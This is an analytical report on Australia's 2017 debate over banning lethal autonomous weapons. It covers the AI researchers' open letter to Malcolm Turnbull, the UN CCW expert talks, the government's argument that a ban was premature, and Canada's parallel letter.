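# Australia in 2017: the AI researchers' letter on autonomous weapons and the founding of a defence autonomy centre

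## Australia before a national AI strategy, and the UN debate on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued since 2014, mostly in Geneva, over whether international law should prohibit such weapons. In November 2017, 122 Australian academics in AI and robotics asked their prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, to back a ban. His government considered a ban premature, and that year it set up the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems (Defence CRC) to research military autonomy. Australia had no national AI strategy at the time, only a consultation paper on the digital economy, a parliamentary report on driverless cars, and research money spread over several agencies.

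### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Toby Walsh, the University of New South Wales professor who organised the 2017 letter, explained autonomous weapons in The Conversation using the example of a Predator drone, an armed aircraft that a crew flies from the ground. A computer could replace the pilot and make the final decision to fire the drone's Hellfire missile, without any other change to the aircraft.

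An ordinary Predator drone is remote-controlled. Its pilot may sit on another continent but still looks at the target and chooses to fire. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article on the website of the Australian Army's research centre, points out that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore excludes such drones from its definition of an autonomous weapon.

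Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, set out much of the vocabulary used in this debate while serving as UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) adopted a definition of LAWS that the US Department of Defense and the campaign group Human Rights Watch had both endorsed. It described a robot as a set of sensors, a processor that selects a response and effectors that carry it out, and it classified weapons by the human's role in that process. If a drone's software marks a truck as hostile but cannot fire until a pilot agrees, the human is "in the loop". If the software will fire unless a supervisor stops it, the human is "on the loop". If nobody is watching, the human is "out of the loop".

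Heyns doubted that supervision would give humans much control in practice, because machines can reach a decision in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no access to the information behind it. A weapon with a nominal supervisor could then effectively be a LAWS.

An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting, while an autonomous one can operate in an open and changing setting. According to Heyns, an autonomous machine's actions may therefore be unpredictable, especially when it meets other autonomous systems. The word "autonomous" does not imply free will or moral agency.

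These terms have never had agreed definitions. The Australian Army uses its own four-step scale: remote operated, automatic, autonomic and autonomous. On that scale, an "automatic" system keeps a human in the loop, whereas Heyns defines the word by the machine's surroundings. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a chapter from a later committee inquiry, records evidence from the research organisation RAND Australia that the American, Chinese and British militaries use similar scales, each of which "differs to some legally significant degree".

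The scope of a ban depends on how LAWS are defined. Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that LAWS did not yet exist, so a treaty would be a pre-emptive ban, one that states agree to before a weapon is in wide use. The Army article said that fully autonomous systems capable of complex decisions did not exist, but that armed forces already used weapons with significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. A treaty with a broad enough definition would therefore cover weapons already in use, so governments that owned them had a reason to care about the wording.

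### The law that already applied

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how states may fight. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians.

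How hard it is for a machine to follow these rules depends on where it fights. A weapon used against submarines or in empty desert may encounter no civilians, so a modest ability to recognise targets could be enough. In a city, the same weapon would have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* acknowledges that there is no precise formula for this, and adds that human soldiers don't reliably do it well either.

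Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In an Article 36 review, reviewers ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its user can control its harmful effects. Australia's Department of Defence told a parliamentary committee that it reviews new and materially modified weapons before it acquires or uses them. Someone can still use a weapon unlawfully after it passes review, because the targeting rules apply to each attack.

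Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Compliance was also uneven. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), governments were still promising to urge states that conducted no reviews to begin.

Supporters of a ban wanted a further standard, meaningful human control, under which a person must really govern the choice of targets and the use of force. The phrase came from a British non-government organisation that is itself called Article 36. One common account gives it three parts:

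- the operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon;
- the operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful;
- engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that control is effective.

A drone operator who approved every target the software proposed, without time to examine any of them, would meet none of these requirements, except perhaps the one for training.

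Lawyers disagree about whether the standard of meaningful human control adds anything to existing law. Some consider it a new principle of humanitarian law, equal to distinction and proportionality, which states need because the old principles were written for human attackers. Others think it restates what a lawful attack already involves, since a commander who checks the weapon's limits, the likely presence of civilians and the expected advantage has exercised control by doing so. The Army article took the second view. It nevertheless recommended that Australia write the standard into policy, as guidance for commanders, and saw merit in a treaty that would hold other states to the same rules.

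### From Heyns's report to the Group of Governmental Experts

In a statement that Lawfare reproduced, Heyns presented his report on 30 May 2013 and called for a global pause, rather than a permanent ban, on developing and deploying these weapons. The report recommended national moratoria and a high-level panel to work out an international policy. Heyns argued that little may be known about a weapon's risks before anyone builds it, but once it exists, the people and states with a stake in it may block efforts to control it. He pointed out that armed forces had first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance and had ruled out using them to attack, but changed their minds once the technology offered an advantage.

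That November the discussion moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It had 123 member states by December 2016, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Campaigners liked the forum because its members had set a precedent in 1995 by pre-emptively banning blinding laser weapons. Its drawback was the consensus rule, which lets a single government block an agreement.

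Delegations from 87 countries attended the first informal meeting, on 13–16 May 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. The meetings produced no commitments, and the chairs issued the reports on their own responsibility.

An Australian Senate committee considered autonomous weapons during a 2015 inquiry into unmanned military platforms. Defence assured the senators that where lethal force was involved "a trained operator will remain responsible". The committee was not convinced that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only constraint, and it thought an additional CCW protocol was the most likely way to regulate the weapons. It recommended that the government support international efforts to establish a regulatory regime, which was well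 short of a ban.

In December 2016, at the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in Geneva, 89 states agreed to formalise the talks by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* welcomed the decision as a step towards prohibition, since earlier groups of this kind had led to negotiations on new protocols. Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* was less optimistic, saying that talks would continue but regulation remained unlikely. The group's mandate gave some support to this view, as it allowed the group to discuss the weapons and make recommendations but not to negotiate a treaty.

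The CCW Group of Governmental Experts was due to meet for ten days in 2017, beginning on 21 August, but the UN cancelled the August session because a small number of states had not paid their contributions. More than 100 founders of AI and robotics companies had timed an open letter for that day, and they used it to complain about the cancellation and warn of an arms race. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that the group finally met on 13–17 November, for five days instead of ten. By then, nineteen countries supported a pre-emptive ban, but Australia did not.

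### Civilian AI policy in 2017

The industry portfolio was mainly responsible for non-military AI, which the federal government did not yet treat as a separate policy area. Canada and China published national AI strategies in 2017, while the Turnbull government was still asking the public what a strategy for the whole digital economy should contain.

The industry minister, Arthur Sinodinos, released the Australian Government's consultation paper *The digital economy* (2017) on 19 September. Its catalogue entry lists three themes: infrastructure, regulation and trust; business capability; and digital skills and inclusion. AI was one of four emerging technologies on which the government invited views, along with 5G, blockchain and quantum computing, according to Computerworld's *Govt to launch 'Digital Economy Strategy'*. The government also asked which technologies Australian firms should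 lead in and which they should be a "fast follower" in, as quoted in OpenGov Asia's summary. The security questions concerned privacy and cyber attacks, and none of the three themes dealt with military uses of AI.

Ed Husic (2017), of the Labor opposition, accused the government in *Delivering Australia's Digital Economy One Consultation Paper at a Time* of having "completely vacated the digital economy space" and scoffed at a paper that would "hopefully, possibly" lead to a strategy. His criticism was partisan, but he had a point about the slow pace. Labor had published a digital economy strategy in 2011 and updated it in 2013, while the Turnbull government's A$1.1 billion innovation programme, running since December 2015, had not produced an AI plan.

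Innovation and Science Australia, an independent statutory board that advised the government on research policy, gave stronger advice when it answered the consultation late in 2017. In its response, *Digital economy consultation*, the board saw "a burning need to be bold" about AI and machine learning. It cited an estimate that China had more than two-fifths of the world's trained AI scientists, and warned that Australian companies struggled to find skilled staff. It asked for a whole-of-nation AI programme led by a single institution, with industry, universities and public research agencies taking part.

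One line of that proposal mentioned the "security, ethical and regulatory environment" for AI. Otherwise the board treated AI as a matter of skills and competitiveness, and its section on the subject does not mention weapons. The board had marked the submission in confidence until the release of its long-term plan, *Australia 2030: Prosperity through Innovation*, so this advice was not public when the researchers wrote to Turnbull. The plan came out on 30 January 2018 (Davis 2018, *Prosperity through innovation*). The plan's eighth recommendation was that the coming digital economy strategy prioritise advanced AI capability "in the medium- to long-term".

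Parliament came closest to the questions that autonomous weapons raise in an inquiry into driverless vehicles. In November 2016 the transport minister, Darren Chester, asked a House of Representatives committee to study these vehicles, and the committee tabled its report on 11 September 2017. Parliament of Australia's *Social issues relating to land-based automated vehicles in Australia* (2017) has chapters on safety, including its ethics, and on who is legally responsible when a vehicle with no driver causes an accident. Lawyers ask much the same question about drones with no pilot. However, the inquiry covered only land-based vehicles, and its concerns were insurance, jobs, public transport and access for people with disabilities.

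The committee also recommended that the Commonwealth use the term "automated vehicles" instead of "autonomous" and adopt SAE J3016, an engineering standard that grades vehicles by level of automation. The Australian Government (2018) agreed in June 2018, noting that its agencies already used the term for road vehicles, but allowed for different language off the road, in mining or agriculture. Defence had by then used "autonomous" in the name of its new research centre.

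Research was further along than policy. In March 2017 the government promised A$55 million over ten years to iMOVE, a cooperative research centre (a partnership of government, companies and universities) for smart transport. The partners were to add A$178.8 million in cash and in kind. Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, applied machine learning to transport systems and the upkeep of structures such as the Sydney Harbour Bridge. CSIRO's robotics group built autonomous vehicles for mines and industrial sites and worked with Boeing, Rio Tinto Aluminium and Caterpillar. University researchers relied heavily on competitive grants from the Australian Research Council, which funded AI as one field among many.

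These circles overlapped with the one that produced the letter. Walsh, the best-known Australian campaigner for a ban, had held a post at Data61, the government's AI research body. The transcript of his evidence on driverless cars to the Parliament of New South Wales (2016) listed him both as a professor and as a research group leader at Data61.

### What came after

The first dedicated AI funding came in the 2018–19 budget. Replying to the *Australia 2030* plan in May 2018, the Australian Government (2018) accepted the AI recommendation and committed A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The money was for AI projects with industry, PhD scholarships, school materials, a technology roadmap by Data61 and a national AI ethics framework. The commitment did not include the whole-of-nation programme that the board had asked for. The same budget gave almost nine times as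 much, A$261.8 million, to satellite imagery and positioning technology.

The government had promised the digital economy strategy for the first half of 2018 but published it in December 2018, as *Australia's Tech Future*. The ethics framework produced eight voluntary principles in November 2019, including fairness, transparency, contestability and accountability. They were written for AI in general, but Defence later told the parliamentary committee on autonomous weapons that the framework was one of several sources for its own policy on responsible AI.

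Australia took longer to produce a plan for AI itself. The Morrison government sought public views through *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* and published an AI Action Plan in June 2021. The Albanese government released its *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025, eight years after the researchers' letter. Its ministers presented the plan as a roadmap to an "AI-enabled economy" that would balance innovation against protection from risk.

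## The researchers' case for a ban

Toby Walsh and 121 other researchers wrote to Malcolm Turnbull in a letter dated 2 November, *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017). It became public on 7 November, according to IBTimes UK, six days before the UN's Group of Governmental Experts first met in Geneva. The researchers asked Australia to announce at the coming CCW meetings that it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, becoming the 20th country to do so, and to commit to working with other states on a new agreement to achieve one.

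In their letter, the researchers applauded Turnbull for putting innovation at the centre of his plans, praised public investment in AI through the Australian Research Council and Data61, and offered the government their expertise. Five of them listed Data61 as an employer, and Peter Corke directed a centre for robotic vision that the Research Council funded. Six came from the Australian Centre for Field Robotics at the University of Sydney. Robert Sparrow, of Monash University's bioethics centre, was one of the few from outside computing and engineering.

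Walsh wrote in The Conversation that about a dozen deans and heads of school had signed. On his web page, *Open Letter to PM of Australia*, he counted all 122 signatories as faculty members, though a few listed only Data61 or, in Ross Quinlan's case, a company. The signatures show that senior researchers across the country were worried, but the organisers did not say how many people they had approached, so the total does not show what share of the field agreed.

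The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) lists, with dates, the nineteen countries that Australia would have joined in calling for a ban. Pakistan was the first, on 30 May 2013, the day Heyns presented his report. Twelve were Latin American, and five of those joined within two days in December 2016. The remaining six were Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Zimbabwe, the Holy See and the State of Palestine. None of the nineteen was a NATO member, so the support of Australia, a close American ally, would have mattered beyond adding one more country to the list.

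During the Geneva meeting, Iraq became the 20th country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Brazil and Uganda followed that same week, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017). By March 2020, the campaign's *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) listed thirty countries calling for a ban, and Australia was not among them.

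The treaty the researchers asked for still does not exist. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 130 states favour a legally binding instrument, but such an instrument could regulate some weapons without banning them. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

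### Two earlier letters

Walsh had already helped to organise two international letters on the subject. More than 1,000 AI researchers had signed the first when it came out in 2015 at the field's main conference, in Buenos Aires. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky also endorsed it. By August 2017 it had over 17,000 signatories according to Scimex's copy of a later press release, *Killer robots* (2017), or over 20,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's copy, *Killer robots* (2017). Walsh believed that this letter had helped bring about formal UN talks. It may have, although informal talks had begun a year before it appeared.

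The next letter came from company founders. Walsh released it in Melbourne on 21 August 2017, when the same conference met there. It had 116 signatories from 26 countries, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, then at Google's DeepMind. By November, UNSW counted 137. Before the letter, only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban.

The organisers also presented the founders' letter as a call for a ban, but it ended with a vaguer plea for the UN to "find a way to protect us all from these ...". The Australian researchers asked one government to take a specific diplomatic step, which made their letter easier to answer or refuse.

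### The moral line

The researchers' central claim was moral. They wrote that weapons which "remove meaningful human control" over targets and lethal force "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". They quoted Heyns's observation that machines "lack morality and mortality", and that many people think machines should therefore have no power of life and death over humans. They offered little other argument for this moral line.

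In a parallel letter to Canada's prime minister, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) drew the same line in the same words. Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in an accompanying statement that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines was wrong "no matter which side builds or uses them", and that efficacy alone could never justify it. On this view, it would be wrong to use even a machine that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

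Anthony Finn, who directed the Defence & Systems Institute at the University of South Australia, had considered the question in legal terms when Scimex collected expert reactions to the founders' letter in August. He compared autonomous weapons with "fire-and-forget" weapons, such as missiles that pursue a target without help after launch. In his account, a person using a fire-and-forget weapon still weighs the military advantage of the attack against the likely civilian harm and is accountable for the result, whereas nobody makes that judgement with an autonomous weapon.

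But Finn argued that the legal standard is "one of reasonableness, not perfection". A weapon is unlawful in itself either because nobody could direct it discriminately at lawful targets under any circumstances or because of the suffering it causes, and autonomy changes neither test. He added that autonomous weapons "might well reduce collateral damage", as fire-and-forget weapons had. He wanted rules on when armed forces could use them and who would answer for violations.

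Finn's reading of the law is sound, but his precedent is weaker than it looks. By his own account, people still made the proportionality judgement when they used fire-and-forget weapons. If those weapons spared civilians, that is evidence that machines can aim well, but it is little evidence of whether they can judge if an attack is proportionate. Finn acknowledged that the algorithms for such judgements were "yet to be developed". Someone who holds Kerr's view could also accept Finn's whole legal argument and still refuse to use the weapon.

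Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch answered the legal argument more directly when she spoke in Geneva for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017). She said there were strong reasons to believe that fully autonomous weapons "could never replicate" the human characteristics needed to comply with the law, and that existing ways of holding people accountable were poorly suited to the harm the weapons would cause. This is a strong claim, though Wareham acknowledged in the same sentence that the capabilities of future technology are uncertain. The campaign's moral objection does not depend on that prediction, and it also extends to policing and border control, which the Australians did not mention.

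The researchers' moral objection was to weapons without meaningful human control, so a minister could agree with them, promise that people would stay in charge of Australia's own weapons, and still see no need for a treaty. The foreign minister, Julie Bishop, responded in much this way when she said that a ban was premature. Wareham answered such assurances by saying that policy "can expire, be overridden, and replaced", whereas a treaty would be harder to abandon.

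### Unreliable now, too powerful later

Walsh also made a practical argument that is not in the letter. "I'm most worried not about smart AI but stupid AI," he wrote in The Conversation. He expected simple autonomous weapons within a few years and thought existing technology could not make life-or-death decisions correctly. He told The Armidale Express that a battlefield was the last place a roboticist would want to put a robot. Mary-Anne Williams, a robotics researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, had said in August that a killer robot built at the time would resemble "an unhappy, unstable toddler wielding an AK47".

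This judgement has held up well. Reevely (*For Canada, the march of the killer robots*, 2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic considered even its most advanced systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Leah West, a former Canadian officer who teaches international affairs at Carleton University, told Reevely that current systems were not ready to attack targets in areas where civilians live. But she saw little risk to innocent people where only combatants are in range, and noted that Ukrainian attack drones can already switch to an automated mode as they near their targets. If West is right, unreliability is a much stronger reason to ban autonomous weapons in cities than at sea or on a front line that civilians have left. The objection also weakens as the machines become more reliable.

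Walsh had a different worry, that capable machines would become weapons of mass destruction. "One programmer will be able to control a whole army," he wrote. An army needs thousands of soldiers who are willing to fight, and a fleet of remote-controlled drones needs crews. If weapons needed neither, the number a small group could use would depend mainly on how many it could buy. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had signed the founders' letter, described inch-wide drones of the kind sold in toy shops, carrying explosives and the right software, in SBS's *Open letter calls UN to ban 'killer robots'* (2017).

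The researchers made a shorter version of this argument in their letter, using the founders' wording almost unchanged. They wrote that autonomous weapons would permit war at a greater scale than ever before and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", and that machines would determine who lives and dies as a result. The speed of these weapons is therefore part of the moral objection, because a person who cannot follow a battle cannot meaningfully control it.

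It is harder to say how far events have borne this out. Activists told ABC News in November 2026 that armed drones that could strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not widely used. Walsh's "few years" was about right for the simple systems, but nobody has yet fought with the programmer's army.

The researchers did not oppose military AI as such. They listed the military, along with medicine and education, among the fields for which AI already supported a growing variety of products. Walsh told The Armidale Express that smart machines had plenty of beneficial military uses, from surveillance to mine clearing. The campaign also denied that it wanted to prohibit autonomous military systems. So the signatories did not object in principle to the A$50 million programme of research on military autonomy that the government had announced in July.

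A ban is hard to define because a permitted machine can be nearly the same as a forbidden one, as in Walsh's own Predator example. The photographs sent with the August press release made the distinction less clear. They included the MQ-9 Reaper, which a crew flies remotely, and the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against incoming missiles and that navies had used for decades.

### Whether a ban could prevent an arms race

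The letter also omits Walsh's best-known warning. He said in UNSW's press release that without a ban "there will be an arms race to develop increasingly capable autonomous ...". The reasoning, familiar from other weapons, is that each state builds them for fear that its rivals will, and all end up less safe than if none had.

Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. He told SBS in August that Russia, China and North Korea would not sign a ban, that nobody could verify compliance, and that Australia would be at "a severe disadvantage" if it gave up weapons its adversaries kept. Davis spoke as if those states were already using lethal autonomous weapons on a large scale, but offered no evidence that they were. His point about verification is much stronger. Inspectors can count missiles, but a few lines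 of software may determine whether a drone needs a pilot's permission to fire, and its owner can change them after an inspection.

Williams shared part of this worry but still signed the letter to Turnbull in November. She had signed the 2015 letter because she found state-sponsored killer robots "a terrifying prospect". In August 2017, however, she told Scimex that enforcing a ban would be "highly problematic", and that stopping Australia from developing defensive robots would leave it vulnerable to countries and groups that ignored the rules. Individuals could already print a gun or launch a bomb from a shop-bought drone. But she also thought wars would become more likely once robots were the main casualties, because the prospect of losing human lives now deters governments from starting them. She concluded that a ban "cannot be the only strategy". That view is compatible with signing the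 November letter, though the letter does not include her reservations.

The campaigners' main reply to the enforcement problem was that a ban would stigmatise the weapons. Walsh conceded in The Conversation that nobody could stop the development of AI. But states could still make it morally unacceptable to kill with it, as they had done with chemical and biological weapons, and campaigners expected the norm to influence even governments that never joined a treaty. James Harland, a computer scientist at RMIT University who also signed in November, saw a chance to write the law before the weapons spread. He had seen the legacy of land mines in Vietnam, where those laid more than forty years earlier still killed or maimed hundreds of people a year.

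Stigma is a partial answer to Davis because it does not require inspectors, but it works best when everyone can see that someone has broken the rule. A gas attack leaves victims with recognisable injuries, whereas a missile does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target. Russell himself was "not at all confident" that the UN would act, and said the outcome depended on the United States, Britain, Russia and China.

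Daniel Araya, of Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, has since used the argument from speed to conclude that automated war is inevitable. He told Reevely that AI is too fast and too efficient for people to stay between the machine and the fighting. Araya still wanted international limits, but found no institution able to impose them.

### The appeal to Australia's disarmament record

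The researchers told Turnbull that by backing a ban Australia could "reclaim its position of moral leadership", which it had held on nuclear non-proliferation. They added that the issue was more pressing because Australia had recently been elected to the UN Human Rights Council, where Heyns had first raised it.

The researchers could point to Australia's record on arms control. In 1996, after India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. A government that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons might well have needed to bypass the CCW in the same way.

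Australia's leadership on nuclear non-proliferation was an awkward example for the researchers to use in 2017. That year most of the world's states negotiated a treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons. Australia, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, had voted against holding the talks and stayed away from them. Non-proliferation aims to stop more states from acquiring a weapon that a few already have, but the researchers wanted a prohibition for everyone, the kind of treaty Australia had just refused to negotiate. Chemical weapons would have been a better precedent, since Australia had worked for a complete ban on those.

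Walsh was aware of the change, and had told SBS in August that Australia had been "rather unhelpful" on autonomous weapons and seemed "more careful to follow the US lead". The word "reclaim" in the letter implies the same criticism more politely. Elsewhere he overstated the progress of the nuclear treaty, writing that it had reached the fifty signatures it needed to become law. It needed fifty ratifications, which took until October 2020, and no nuclear-armed state had joined.

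### The Canadian letter and what Ottawa did

The Canadian letter to Justin Trudeau had the same date, and most of its sentences match the Australian ones. Kerr wrote it with four AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, counted more than 200 signatories when the letter was released, and the total later passed 650. Like the Australians, the signatories asked their country to become the 20th to support a ban.

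The main difference was that the Australians cited nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, while Kerr and colleagues cited the Ottawa Treaty, the landmine ban that Canada's foreign minister had initiated in 1996. The treaty suited their purpose much better because it was a prohibition and Canada had led it. It is also an example of the stigma that campaigners hoped for, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

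Some states at the CCW also objected that a ban would harm AI research in general. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada said the two letters showed such concerns to be "misplaced". The letters do show that many of the people whose work might have suffered did not share the fear. Bengio thought that autonomous weapons, rather than a ban, would hold back AI's good applications.

Canada's government at first maintained that existing humanitarian law was enough, as The Ploughshares Monitor's *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020) recounts. But in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (2019), dated 13 December, Trudeau told his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to work with other countries towards a ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons. This went further than anything the Australian government had offered.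 Trudeau wrote that his priorities drew heavily on his party's election platform, but it is unclear whether the researchers had influenced that platform.

Global Affairs Canada officials took note of the instruction, titling a February 2020 memorandum to the minister *Delivering on mandate letter priority*. Yet Canada was missing from the campaign's list of thirty countries a month later, and its delegates said nothing during a week of CCW sessions in September, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. Champagne's successor, Marc Garneau, inherited the instruction, but Trudeau apparently dropped it for the next minister, Mélanie Joly. *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022), published in The Ploughshares Monitor, concluded that "the mandate was never implemented."

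In March 2022 Canada joined Australia, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices that appeared to be voluntary. It did not support a rival proposal from 23 countries to limit certain weapons. The Monitor attributed this partly to American influence and partly to a defence department that wanted to keep its options open. Walsh had said something similar about Australia.

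Canada continued to oppose the weapons while doubting the need for a treaty. The Government of Canada's 2024 submission to the UN, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, said that weapons without human control and accountability would break humanitarian law, but that it was "unclear at this stage" what gaps a new instrument would fill. Martin's *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* called this "studied ambiguity" in July 2026 and urged Ottawa to support negotiations on a binding agreement. By then Canada's defence AI strategy required a human in the loop for any use of lethal force, but Martin found no meaningful domestic constraints on developing autonomous weapons.

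## The government's case against a ban

The Australian government had rejected a ban eleven months before the researchers asked for one. In December 2016, at the conference that set up the Group of Governmental Experts, Australia (2016) told the other CCW members that it considered "a sweeping prohibition of autonomous weapons systems to be premature". Ambassador John Quinn supported more talks and creating the new group, but did not propose a treaty.

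When the letter came out in November 2017, the Armidale Express reported that the Prime Minister's Office had not responded to a request for comment and that the Department of Defence had not answered questions about the regulation of autonomous weapons and their place in its strategy. Within days, at the expert group's first meeting in Geneva on 13–17 November, Australia (2017) repeated the line about a "sweeping prohibition" almost word for word. In its statement to the treaty's members a week later, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017), Australia also called a "pre-emptive prohibition" premature.

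Julie Bishop, the foreign minister, replied to the researchers on the government's behalf. According to Walsh's summary on *Open Letter to PM of Australia*, she said it was premature to support a pre-emptive ban but that Australia would stay active in the Geneva talks. She also promised that Australia would carry out Article 36 reviews and that there would always be "human interaction" with autonomous weapons.

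That last promise came closest to answering the researchers' moral objection, but it was much weaker than a promise of meaningful human control, because a person who switches a weapon on and walks away has still interacted with it. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Australian Human Rights Commission later told a parliamentary inquiry that most existing LAWS involve some human intervention, "even if only to activate it".

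### Why a ban seemed premature

Australia's statements from 2016 to 2018 add up to a coherent argument that states cannot sensibly prohibit something they cannot define. In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (November 2018), Australia said there was still no agreed definition of LAWS and no broad understanding of how armed forces might use the technology, and that states even disagreed about whether such weapons existed or were viable.

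The government held that waiting for answers left no gap in the law, because humanitarian law and Article 36 reviews already covered new weapons. This part of the argument is stronger than it looks, because reviewers don't need a definition of autonomy. A weapon that cannot tell a tank from a school bus should fail the review whether or not it is classed as autonomous.

The government also thought that a ban could lead to more deaths. In April 2018, Australia (2018) looked forward to discussing how new technology could increase precision and help commanders meet their legal obligations. By November its diplomats had "no doubt" that the benefits of autonomy included avoiding civilian casualties, and they wanted the expert group to give this more attention.

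Finally, Australia argued that no competent military would want the machines campaigners feared most. In November 2017, its diplomats spoke of "the logical impossibility of uncontrolled or unpredictable systems having military utility" and said it was equally impossible for them to pass a weapons review.

Australia's diplomats acknowledged the technology's risks. At the first expert meeting, they said that weapons able to conduct lethal targeting operations "may be closer than many of us had imagined". They warned that cheap autonomous weapons would probably spread beyond the states that first developed them, perhaps to armed groups, and would leave no "traceable precursor materials". They also raised the problem of dual use, noting that private companies now led the research and that a military could easily convert their civilian designs.

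Both risks complicate the arguments for and against a ban. If nobody can trace a weapon's components, a ban will be hard to enforce, as Davis had argued in August. But Article 36 reviews do even less to prevent proliferation. Armed groups do not conduct them, and a state's review of its own drone does not stop others from copying the software. A treaty would not make armed groups obey the law either, but it could reduce the number of governments making and exporting weapons that those groups could acquire.

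### Definitions and benefits

The government was right that states had no agreed definition in 2017. It is less clear why that should have stopped them from negotiating, since states often settle definitions while writing a treaty. Participants at a round table at the Australian National University in March 2021 pointed to earlier pre-emptive bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, according to The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

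Autonomy is hard to define because engineers can add it to an otherwise ordinary weapon, as in Walsh's Predator example. A carelessly worded ban could also have covered the defensive autonomous systems that Australia said at the round table it was interested in fielding.

This objection is now much weaker. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report that includes a characterisation of LAWS and a requirement for human judgement and control. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called it "a monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The agreed text may well be looser than a treaty would need, but governments can no longer say that they have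 no common description to start from.

The claimed humanitarian benefits are harder to judge, because the Australian statements gave no evidence for them. The statements also did not distinguish better aim from better judgement, and Finn's comparison with fire-and-forget weapons has the same weakness. A benefit counts against a ban only if it comes from letting the machine choose the target. It plausibly does in some cases, such as when a ship is attacked by more missiles than its crew can track, but that doesn't show that it would in a town.

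### Reviewing a weapon that learns

In 2016 Australia admitted that weapons "designed to learn, and to change the way they operate as they learn" would be "particularly challenging" to test, verify and review.

Suppose Defence wants to buy a drone that searches an area for mobile missile launchers and attacks them without human approval. The reviewers first need to know what the drone is for and where commanders intend to use it. They then see from the results of desert trials that the software recognised nearly all the launchers and left other vehicles alone, so they conclude that its users can direct it at lawful targets. They approve it for use in open country with little civilian traffic.

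The drone then enters combat, and after each mission its software adjusts itself using the strikes its crew has confirmed. For several weeks every long-bodied truck it encounters happens to be a launcher, so the software comes to rely on the truck's length and stops using the features that mattered in the trials. The next long-bodied truck is a fuel tanker on its way to a village. No engineer has modified the drone since the review, but it no longer behaves like the machine the reviewers approved.

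Defence says it reviews new and "materially modified" weapons, so its lawyers would have to decide whether the drone's learning counts as a modification. If every adjustment counts, the drone must stay on the ground after each mission until someone retests it. If none does, the drone will end up running software that the review never covered. Defence could instead freeze the software during operations, train a new version at base and review that before releasing it. This seems the most sensible answer, but the weapon would no longer learn in the field. The reviewers could also set fixed limits on where and for how long the drone may hunt, whatever it has learned, but those limits would protect civilians only while they stayed out of the area.

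Australia says that an unpredictable system cannot pass a review. If its reviewers apply that test strictly, Australia already bars itself from having a drone that changes unpredictably in the field. The government could have offered to put that rule into a treaty.

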